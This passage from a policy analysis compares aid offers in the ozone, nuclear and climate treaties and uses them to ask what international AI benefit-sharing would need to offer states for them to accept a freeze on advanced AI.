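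The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time. Industrial countries had to halve their CFC use by 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years longer and increase their use up to that level in the meantime. With 1.1 billion people, China could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, about seven times its 1986 consumption as listed in the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). India's ceiling was roughly a hundred times its consumption.

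China and India still refused to join, because the grace period delayed the cost of replacing CFCs but provided no money to cover it. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* describes a dispute inside the Chinese government. The planning commission thought the country lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs, while the ministry for light industry wanted to ratify so that China could keep selling refrigerators abroad. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed aid.

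India's government objected more on principle. It thought the countries that had caused the damage should repair it, and feared depending on foreign companies for substitutes India could not make. Two-thirds of Indian users were small or informal businesses, which officials did not know how to find, let alone convert.

The two countries had a strong bargaining position. If China, India, Indonesia and Brazil had increased their CFC use as forecasters expected, they could have doubled world production from its 1986 level without breaking the treaty.

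### The fund agreed in 1990

Members met in London in June 1990 and amended the treaty. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) contains the new text, which required industrial countries to phase out CFCs by 2000 and created a Multilateral Fund to "meet all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries. These are the extra costs of complying, such as refitting a refrigerator factory, buying a patent or retraining workers.

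The fund had $160 million for its first three years, and could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. The OECD links the extra money to China and India. Donors' assigned annual contributions ranged from $13,333,333 for the United States to $6,276 for Liechtenstein and Malta.

Seven developing and seven industrial countries sat on the committee that ran the fund. If they could not agree, a decision needed two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither group could impose its terms on the other.

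The new text also let a developing country notify the other members that it could not comply because it had received inadequate aid. They could not start proceedings against it until they had met to decide what to do. The disarmament promise in the nuclear treaty had no comparable clause.

In London, India's delegate said that the new text met many of the developing countries' concerns, and China's delegate spoke of useful progress. China ratified in June 1991 and India joined in 1992. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that 17 countries had joined since the London meeting. By 1997 the treaty had 163 members, and the countries that had not joined had only about 120 million people together.

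### Was it the money or the threat to trade?

The treaty also penalised countries for staying out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They agreed to ban imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to consider banning imports of products made using CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits.

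South Korea is the best evidence that the threat of trade restrictions helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol. Its CFC production was growing fast enough that it could probably have become self-sufficient, and it expected the switch to cost far more than the treaty's fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, which trade restrictions could have hit, and it joined in 1992. Korean electronics firms had most reason to fear a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, which members rejected as impractical in 1993.

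The threat of sanctions was weaker against countries with large home markets. China's foam makers sold mostly to Chinese customers, and few of the Indian firms that used CFCs exported anything. Pfluger concludes that aid and the threat of sanctions together changed both governments' calculations. The OECD thinks the fund was critical for China and India, and that once they had joined, hardly any other country could realistically stay out. It also thinks the effect of each factor can't be measured separately.

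More than 20 developing countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Kenya, had joined before the fund existed. This weakens the case that developing countries generally needed money to join, though governments had been discussing a fund since 1989 and some of these countries may have expected it. As with the nuclear treaty, countries that had less to give up joined for less in return.

China's refusal to join without aid could also have been partly a bluff. Its refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, while firms that had switched to CFC-free technology increased theirs. China might therefore have joined later even without the fund, to protect its exporters. But the ministries had agreed that China should sign only if it received aid, and it ratified a year after getting it.

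China was much slower to accept later amendments that restricted methyl bromide, a pesticide. Rich countries had alternatives, but Chinese farmers had not tested them in their own soils and climate. China could not get more money for trials until it ratified, and its agriculture ministry did not want to ratify before the trials. The fund's money did less to win over a government that doubted the substitutes would work.

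### How much money arrived

Between 1991 and 2025, donors pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund and the fund paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund has supported projects in 144 countries, and developing countries have completely phased out CFCs.

The early payments were slower. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Zhao and Ortolano report that some experts suspected rich countries of slowing their payments once the developing countries had ratified. China offered to wait for its own money so that others could be paid.

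India had expected about $2 billion and had received just over $10 million by mid-1995, according to Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995). *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, by the Indian organisation Development Alternatives, later estimated the country's costs at $1.6 billion and the approved aid at $24 million over four years. India had until 2010 to finish its phase-out, so much of the spending still lay ahead. But the fund's budget for all countries up to 1999 was only about $1.3 billion. The promise covered only costs that the committee had agreed to, and India's estimate was evidently much higher than what donors had in mind.

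The OECD noted that paying for conversion also gave some countries a reason to build more CFC plants first, to claim more compensation. Between 1986 and 1994, CFC consumption nearly tripled in India and nearly doubled in China, although most of that growth probably came from people buying refrigerators.

Donors have kept paying for 35 years, but they have recently become less willing. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The budget for the previous three years was $965 million. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that many delegates complained the new sum did not match their needs.

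### Nuclear help and the fuel bank

The nuclear treaty's promise of peaceful technology was much less specific. The IAEA runs a technical cooperation programme that helps countries with cancer treatment, crop breeding, pest control and nuclear safety. Members must pay for inspections through the agency's regular budget, but most of the money for technical cooperation is voluntary. In the early 2020s the target for these contributions was around €90 million a year, for well over 100 countries. Developing countries have complained for decades that they can't rely on this funding. The treaty also offered civilian nuclear explosions, but none ever took place in the countries that were supposed to benefit.

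This help was useful to hospitals and farmers, but there is little sign that it persuaded any government that seriously wanted a bomb to forgo one. It may have had the opposite effect. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) studied civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced a military threat. Civilian projects train engineers and supply equipment, which makes a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed. India, for instance, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

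Under Verdier's formula for joining the nuclear treaty, aid can make a state less willing to join. If a bomb is worth 10 to a state and costs 6, rewards and threats must be worth at least 4, and civilian help worth 1 counts towards that total. But if the same help lowers the cost of a bomb from 6 to 4, rewards and threats must be worth at least 6, so the help adds 1 to the total but raises the amount needed by 2.

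The great majority of states that received civilian nuclear help never started a weapons programme, so Fuhrmann's finding does not mean that most of them wanted weapons. Some governments may also have sought the help because they were already considering a bomb, which would make the help look more dangerous than it was.

Suppliers tried to reduce the danger by offering fuel instead of the technology to make it. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a country that could rely on buying fuel would have less reason to build such a plant. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse enrichment technology to any state without a working plant. Two years later, six supplier countries proposed guaranteeing fuel to states that did not enrich uranium themselves.

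Many developing countries suspected that a guaranteed fuel supply would become a reason to deny them uranium enrichment. They had already accepted a division between states with and without nuclear weapons, and now expected another between states that could make nuclear fuel and states that had to buy it. When the IAEA's board approved a fuel bank in December 2010, no member voted against it, but Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among those that abstained. By then the plan let countries use the bank without giving up their right to enrich.

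The bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received its uranium in late 2019. Donors had pledged about $150 million, a third of it from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation backed by the investor Warren Buffett. The 90 tonnes in storage could fuel one large reactor for about three years. A country can buy from the bank at market prices if a political dispute cuts off its normal supply, but none did in the first five years. The reserve may still reassure members, as insurance does, but no government is known to have given up enrichment because of it.

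The United Arab Emirates did give up enrichment, in a 2009 agreement with the United States that opened the way to American nuclear trade. It was about to order its first reactors, so it benefited immediately. Brazil already had an enrichment industry and would have got only a guarantee against a fuel cut-off that might never happen.

### The late climate money

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. In return, they wanted large emerging economies to limit the growth of their emissions and let others review their progress. The offer helped produce a political accord, but China and India announced their emission targets weeks before the United States backed the $100 billion goal, so the money can't explain those targets.

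The OECD counted $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. By that count, rich countries fell about 17% short in the target year and met the promise two years late.

Even the amount delivered was disputed, because "mobilise" could cover grants, loans and private investment. Loans made up more than two-thirds of the public money in 2022. Oxfam, which values a loan only by how much cheaper it is than a commercial one, put that year's real support at no more than $35 billion. India's finance ministry had already rejected the OECD's first estimate, an average of $57 billion a year for 2013 and 2014, and accepted only $2.2 billion as firmly established. Donors had also not agreed how much each owed, so each could blame the others for the shortfall.

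Developing countries complained about the delay at almost every later summit. In 2021 all governments, including the donors, formally expressed "deep regret" over the missed target. In 2024 rich countries offered to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, while developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. India's delegate called the result an optical illusion. Developing countries asked for more mostly because estimates of need had risen, but the broken promise made it harder for them to trust a new one.

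No developing country left the Paris climate agreement over the missing money, just as few states left the nuclear treaty over disarmament. At the latest summit, in Antalya in November 2026, governments failed to agree on the main political text but made some progress on finance, according to UNFCCC's *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026). Climate talks involve so many other disputes that late payment is at most one cause of such failures.

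### What made the ozone offer work

| | Ozone | Nuclear technology | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the cost defined? | Yes, project by project | No | No, only a round total |
| Was there a substitute for what countries gave up? | Yes, for most of the chemicals | Bought fuel could replace enrichment, but not a bomb | Partly, and often at a high initial cost |
| Who controlled the money? | Donors and recipients equally | The IAEA, with donors free to choose what they gave | Mostly the donors |
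| What did outsiders lose? | Trade in the chemicals and some products | Nuclear supplies, though India got an exemption | Access to some funds |

Joint control was probably not enough by itself. The Green Climate Fund, set up after Copenhagen, also divides its board equally between developed and developing countries, but only a small part of climate finance passes through it. Seats on the board give developing countries little influence over climate finance if donors can send most of their money elsewhere.

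Penalties also work best when most countries have already joined the treaty. In 1990 the ozone treaty's members accounted for over 90% of the production and use of the chemicals it controlled, so non-members had few other places to buy or sell them. France and West Germany weakened the pressure on countries outside the nuclear treaty by being willing to sell them sensitive nuclear plants.

The ozone problem was also unusually cheap to solve. Pfluger argues that the treaty is a poor template because factories merely replaced one group of chemicals with another, and customers hardly noticed which chemicals were in their refrigerators. Donors' pledges to the ozone fund over 35 years total about 5% of what rich countries promised for climate in a single year. A well-designed fund made that bill easier to share, but the same rules might not have persuaded donors to pay a bill hundreds of times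 larger.

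## What would AI benefit-sharing have to offer?

Benefit-sharing could change a government's position if the benefits were worth more than the state expected to lose from a freeze and the government believed it would receive them. The offers that the UN, South Korea and China made in 2026 are far too small for that, and none appears to be conditional on a limit on AI. Several governments also want a say in decisions, which money would not give them.

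### What states could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that leading states or companies could share: income, access to AI systems, and the resources for building them. Some transfers only let people consume more, while others enable a country to build something itself or give it bargaining power over the sender.

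Income is the most flexible form of benefit-sharing. An AI company could pay out part of its profits directly, or a public body could collect the money and distribute it. A government can spend cash on vaccines as easily as on computing, so recipients may value it more than goods of the same price. But Malawi could use the money to build an AI industry only if someone was willing to sell it chips. A share of profits would also rise and fall with the AI industry, which a freeze might shrink, so a fixed sum would protect recipients better.

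Access to AI systems mostly raises consumption too. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost more than a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. Cheaper access could be worth a great deal. Forethought hopes that most of the gains from AI will go to people who combine it with factories, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. But access gives the supplier bargaining power, because the supplier can end it unless the country has downloaded the model.

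Access also does not guarantee a benefit. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN scientific panel found that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. A country needs its own experts to find such faults before a ministry relies on the system.

Resources such as chips, data and trained engineers help a country build AI capability, but each is worth little without the others. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India stayed there, so a training programme without good jobs at home may mainly help foreign employers. Who holds the chips also matters, because a provider can withdraw cloud credits (prepaid use of its data centres) at any time, while chips in a Kenyan data centre would be much harder to take back.

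Dennis and colleagues recommend that poorer countries take part in AI governance, but they treat this separately from the three forms of sharing. For a state deciding whether to accept a limit, a share in decisions should also count as a benefit, because it lets the state influence the terms on which it gets the other benefits. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

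### What was on offer in 2026

The UN has been discussing a fund since 2024, when an advisory body proposed one to "put a floor under the AI divide". The UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers. Those in the lowest tiers, with unreliable electricity and few experts, would get a small amount of local computing and rent the rest from cloud providers. The aim is for every country to be able to adapt models to its own needs. Many are far from that goal, since 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024.

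In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion (UN News, 2026). In July he was still promising to present recommendations soon (Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will probably have to raise much of the money.

If the fund raised all $3 billion and spent it only on chips, it could buy about 96,000 H100s at 2025 prices, with nothing left for electricity or staff. Those chips would provide around 0.6% of the world's AI computing capacity, and would number little more than a third of the processors Nvidia has promised South Korea. In a speech on the United Nations website, Guterres suggested a broader mix of computing credits, shared regional centres and fellowships.

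China has been more specific about training than about money. In July, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). If 130 countries shared them equally, each would get about eight a year. In September, he offered the BRICS countries an open-source AI community and cooperation on large language models, but named no sum or starting date (Xi 2026, *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech*).

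The models matter more than the training places, but Brazil can already download Kimi K2.6 without joining anything. A promise to keep publishing such models would add more, but China has not made one, and *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS* (Stan, 2026) describes Beijing as weighing curbs on its own models. India may also hesitate to rely on China. Chinese analysts quoted in *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026) thought cooperation between the two countries would need greater political trust.

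The only proposal that links sharing to a limit comes from researchers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would let states that join its proposed ban on superintelligence use supervised computing clusters for socially beneficial applications. Wealthier members would give poorer ones technical assistance and share their costs.

| Offer | Status | Size | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN capacity-building fund | Under discussion | Target of $3 billion | Support would depend on a country's tier |
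| South Korea's Global AI Hub | Proposed in September 2026 | Jahangir and Hendrix mention no figure | None mentioned |
| China's offers | Announced in July and September 2026 | 5,000 training places, weather warnings for 30 countries, regional centres | None stated, but the open-source community is for BRICS |
| Supervised computing | Proposed by MIRI | No figure | Members must accept the ban and inspections |

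The first three offers give governments no reason to change their position on a freeze, because a government could accept them and still vote against a compute cap. They may still be good aid.

### How large a transfer would have to be

In the earlier model of a freeze, a state weighs the benefits it would lose against the lower risk of catastrophe. If the freeze leaves it with too little, a transfer has to make up the difference. A government that doubts the promise will ask for more:

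transfer needed = share of race benefits the state must keep − share the freeze leaves it

promise needed = transfer needed ÷ chance that the promise is kept

Suppose the freeze leaves a state with 70% of the benefits it expected from a race, and its government thinks there is a 50% chance that donors will keep their promise.

| Risk in a race | Risk under a freeze | Share it must keep | Transfer needed | Promise needed |
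|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

If Indonesia expected $100 billion from the race, to use an invented figure, it would need $14 billion with the first set of beliefs and would demand a promise of $28 billion. With the second set, it would need $26 billion and demand a promise of $52 billion. Even if it expected only $10 billion, the promise to Indonesia alone would be $2.8 billion with the first set of beliefs, nearly the UN's whole target.

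The calculation assumes that the government cares only about the average outcome. A cautious government would demand more, because it would be left with 0.70 if the promise failed. The calculation also counts help at its full value to the recipient, which overstates the value of a course whose graduates emigrate.

Distrust also raises costs for donors. If a government needs 0.14 but sees only a 50% chance of being paid, a donor that fully intends to pay would have to promise and hand over 0.28. If the donor could raise that perceived chance to 80%, a promise of about 0.18 would be enough. Making a promise more believable may therefore be cheaper than increasing it.

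The design of the limit could reduce the transfer even more. Under the first set of beliefs, the state would need no transfer if a uniform cap let it catch up and so left it with 0.84 of its race benefits instead of 0.70. A two-tier rule that took away the state's own AI programme would increase the transfer needed.

Compensation for losses would also go to different countries than aid for the poorest would. South Korea might lose a great deal from a freeze, while Mali might lose very little if the freeze was short. The UN's fund would help Mali first, which is fairer, but it would do little to win over the near-frontier states with the most to lose.

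### How sharing can undermine a limit

Some of the most valuable things to share are also the most dangerous. Chips used to train a model that advises Bengali farmers could also be used to train one that breaks into computer systems. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to AI resources could help criminals and terrorists. They also warn that sharing technology could draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, by improving its chance of winning. Civilian nuclear assistance had a similar effect when it made weapons programmes cheaper.

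In the payoff model, this increases the transfer the state needs. Suppose sharing chips raises the risk under the freeze from 5% to 10%, while the risk in a race stays at 20%. The state must now keep 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89, of its race benefits, so the transfer it needs rises from 0.14 to 0.19. If sharing raised the risk to 20%, the freeze would be no safer than the race and the state would need the full 0.30. The extra risk would also fall on every other country, including those that received nothing.

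Sharing only services avoids most of this, because the supplier keeps the model and can block dangerous uses. But hospitals and tax offices then depend on a system that a foreign government can switch off, as Washington did in June 2026. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that has planned around shared benefits can end up more vulnerable than before if the supplier withdraws them. Suppliers might also attach conditions that keep the country dependent, such as a ban on developing competing models.

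Published models are a partial solution, and a freeze would make them more useful. A downloaded model falls behind within months during a race, but under a freeze it would stay close to the best available, so a single release could serve Peru's hospitals for years. But nobody can recall a published model if it turns out to be dangerous, and users can remove its safeguards. Leading states could reduce that risk by releasing only models that had already been in wide use for a year or two.

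Supervised computing, as in MIRI's plan, is another compromise. A university in Dhaka could run a medical model but could not secretly train a larger one. This protects the limit better than unsupervised chips would, but it gives inspectors a say over everyday research.

Some help, such as building rural phone masts, hardly conflicts with a limit because it can't be used to train superintelligence. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and with applications that serve development goals. The UN panel found that AI tools for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. For the poorest states, such help is probably the best use of the first few billion dollars. It would do much less for India, which already has an AI industry and wants to build its own models.

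### How to make the promises believable

**Jointly run data centres.** Dennis and colleagues suggest that states pool computing as European countries pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN. If Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania owned a centre together and kept copies of models there, no foreign company could cut off their access to those models by closing their accounts. Joint inspection would also make it harder for one of them to use the chips for forbidden training.

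The owners need the right to keep running the models without the supplier's permission. Having the servers in their own country is not enough, because under the June order Anthropic would have had to cut off British customers even if it served them from a British data centre. The owners would still depend on foreign companies for replacement chips, so joint ownership would give them years of security at most.

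A treaty could make payments automatic by putting a levy on AI sales or new chips and sending the money straight to a fund, so that donors' parliaments would not have to approve it every year. A levy of 1% on sales of $300 billion would raise $3 billion annually. Since one Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip, a levy on chips would be fairly easy to collect. A government could still repeal the levy, but that would be more conspicuous than paying late, as donors did with climate finance. Donors could also pay several years in advance into an account that they control jointly with recipients.

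A useful access guarantee would promise foreign customers the same terms as American ones, give them notice before any cut-off and let them keep using what they already had. In June, India asked for something like the last of these. Such a guarantee would be hard to enforce. Forethought suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to supply China instead, and even that allies could demand "kill switches" on American data centres in case the United States broke its promise. The United States seems unlikely to accept such switches, and countries without chip factories, such as Bangladesh, could not threaten to supply China.

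Forethought also worries that the United States might no longer need its allies once it had superintelligence, and could then safely break its promises to them. A freeze would help because, as long as nobody built superintelligence, the United States would still need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips, so the Netherlands and Taiwan would keep their leverage.

Benefit-sharing could give recipients a vote on how to spend the money, on the limit itself, or on both. The ozone fund let recipients vote on spending, and its rule that both rich and poor members must agree could work for an AI fund. Votes on the limit would be worth more to Pakistan or Barbados, because members could then refuse to extend a cap if the promised help had not come.

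These votes are also the hardest concession to get. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". It also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the two leading states can evidently agree on some things without giving anyone else a vote.

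A right to leave limits what a state can lose. Suppose a ten-year freeze without the promised transfer leaves a state 0.14 short, spread evenly over the period. If the state can leave after the first missed annual payment, it loses about 0.014 instead. That assumes it can resume its AI programme where it left off, which the exit rules in MIRI's draft would prevent.

But an easy exit would weaken the freeze, since a government could leave over a minor dispute about money. A better clause might let the limit lapse only after donors had missed payments for two years in a row. Of the five remedies, automatic payments and a conditional exit look the most practical, because they do not require the United States to accept a world body with power over its companies. They would do more to protect a state's income than to protect its access to AI.

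### Which objections a transfer would answer

Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo would be the easiest to satisfy. If they received the technology and training they asked for, their governments would have little reason to oppose a cap that only American and Chinese companies could reach.

Malaysia and South Africa want a fairer share of the gains. Malaysia could get one by owning part of the data centres on its territory, or by taxing them more heavily. South Africa wants to process more of its own minerals, so it would probably care more about factories and trade terms than about computing credits.

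Money would not address Pakistan's objection to "gatekeeping" or Barbados's demand to help write the rules. A large payment in return for silence might even confirm the suspicion that a few powers had already decided everything. Both governments would need votes or at least a place in the negotiations, and Pakistan would also want a limit that does not keep it behind the leading states.

India's objection is harder to meet, because cheap access to American models would not address its claimed right to develop its own. Shared computing might help, provided the cap was uniform and well above the size of India's current models. But no transfer is likely to make India accept a rule that ranked it below China, just as an exemption for reactor fuel did not make it accept the nuclear treaty.

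Nigeria might support limits on advanced AI in return for benefit-sharing, which could pay for the uses of AI that its government wants. If the government thinks the risk is low, though, the price of its support is closer to 0.26 than to 0.14.

No transfer would resolve President Milei's objection, and he would also oppose an international fund that taxed AI companies. A freeze could work without Argentina's signature, but other countries would then have to stop their companies from moving forbidden training runs there.
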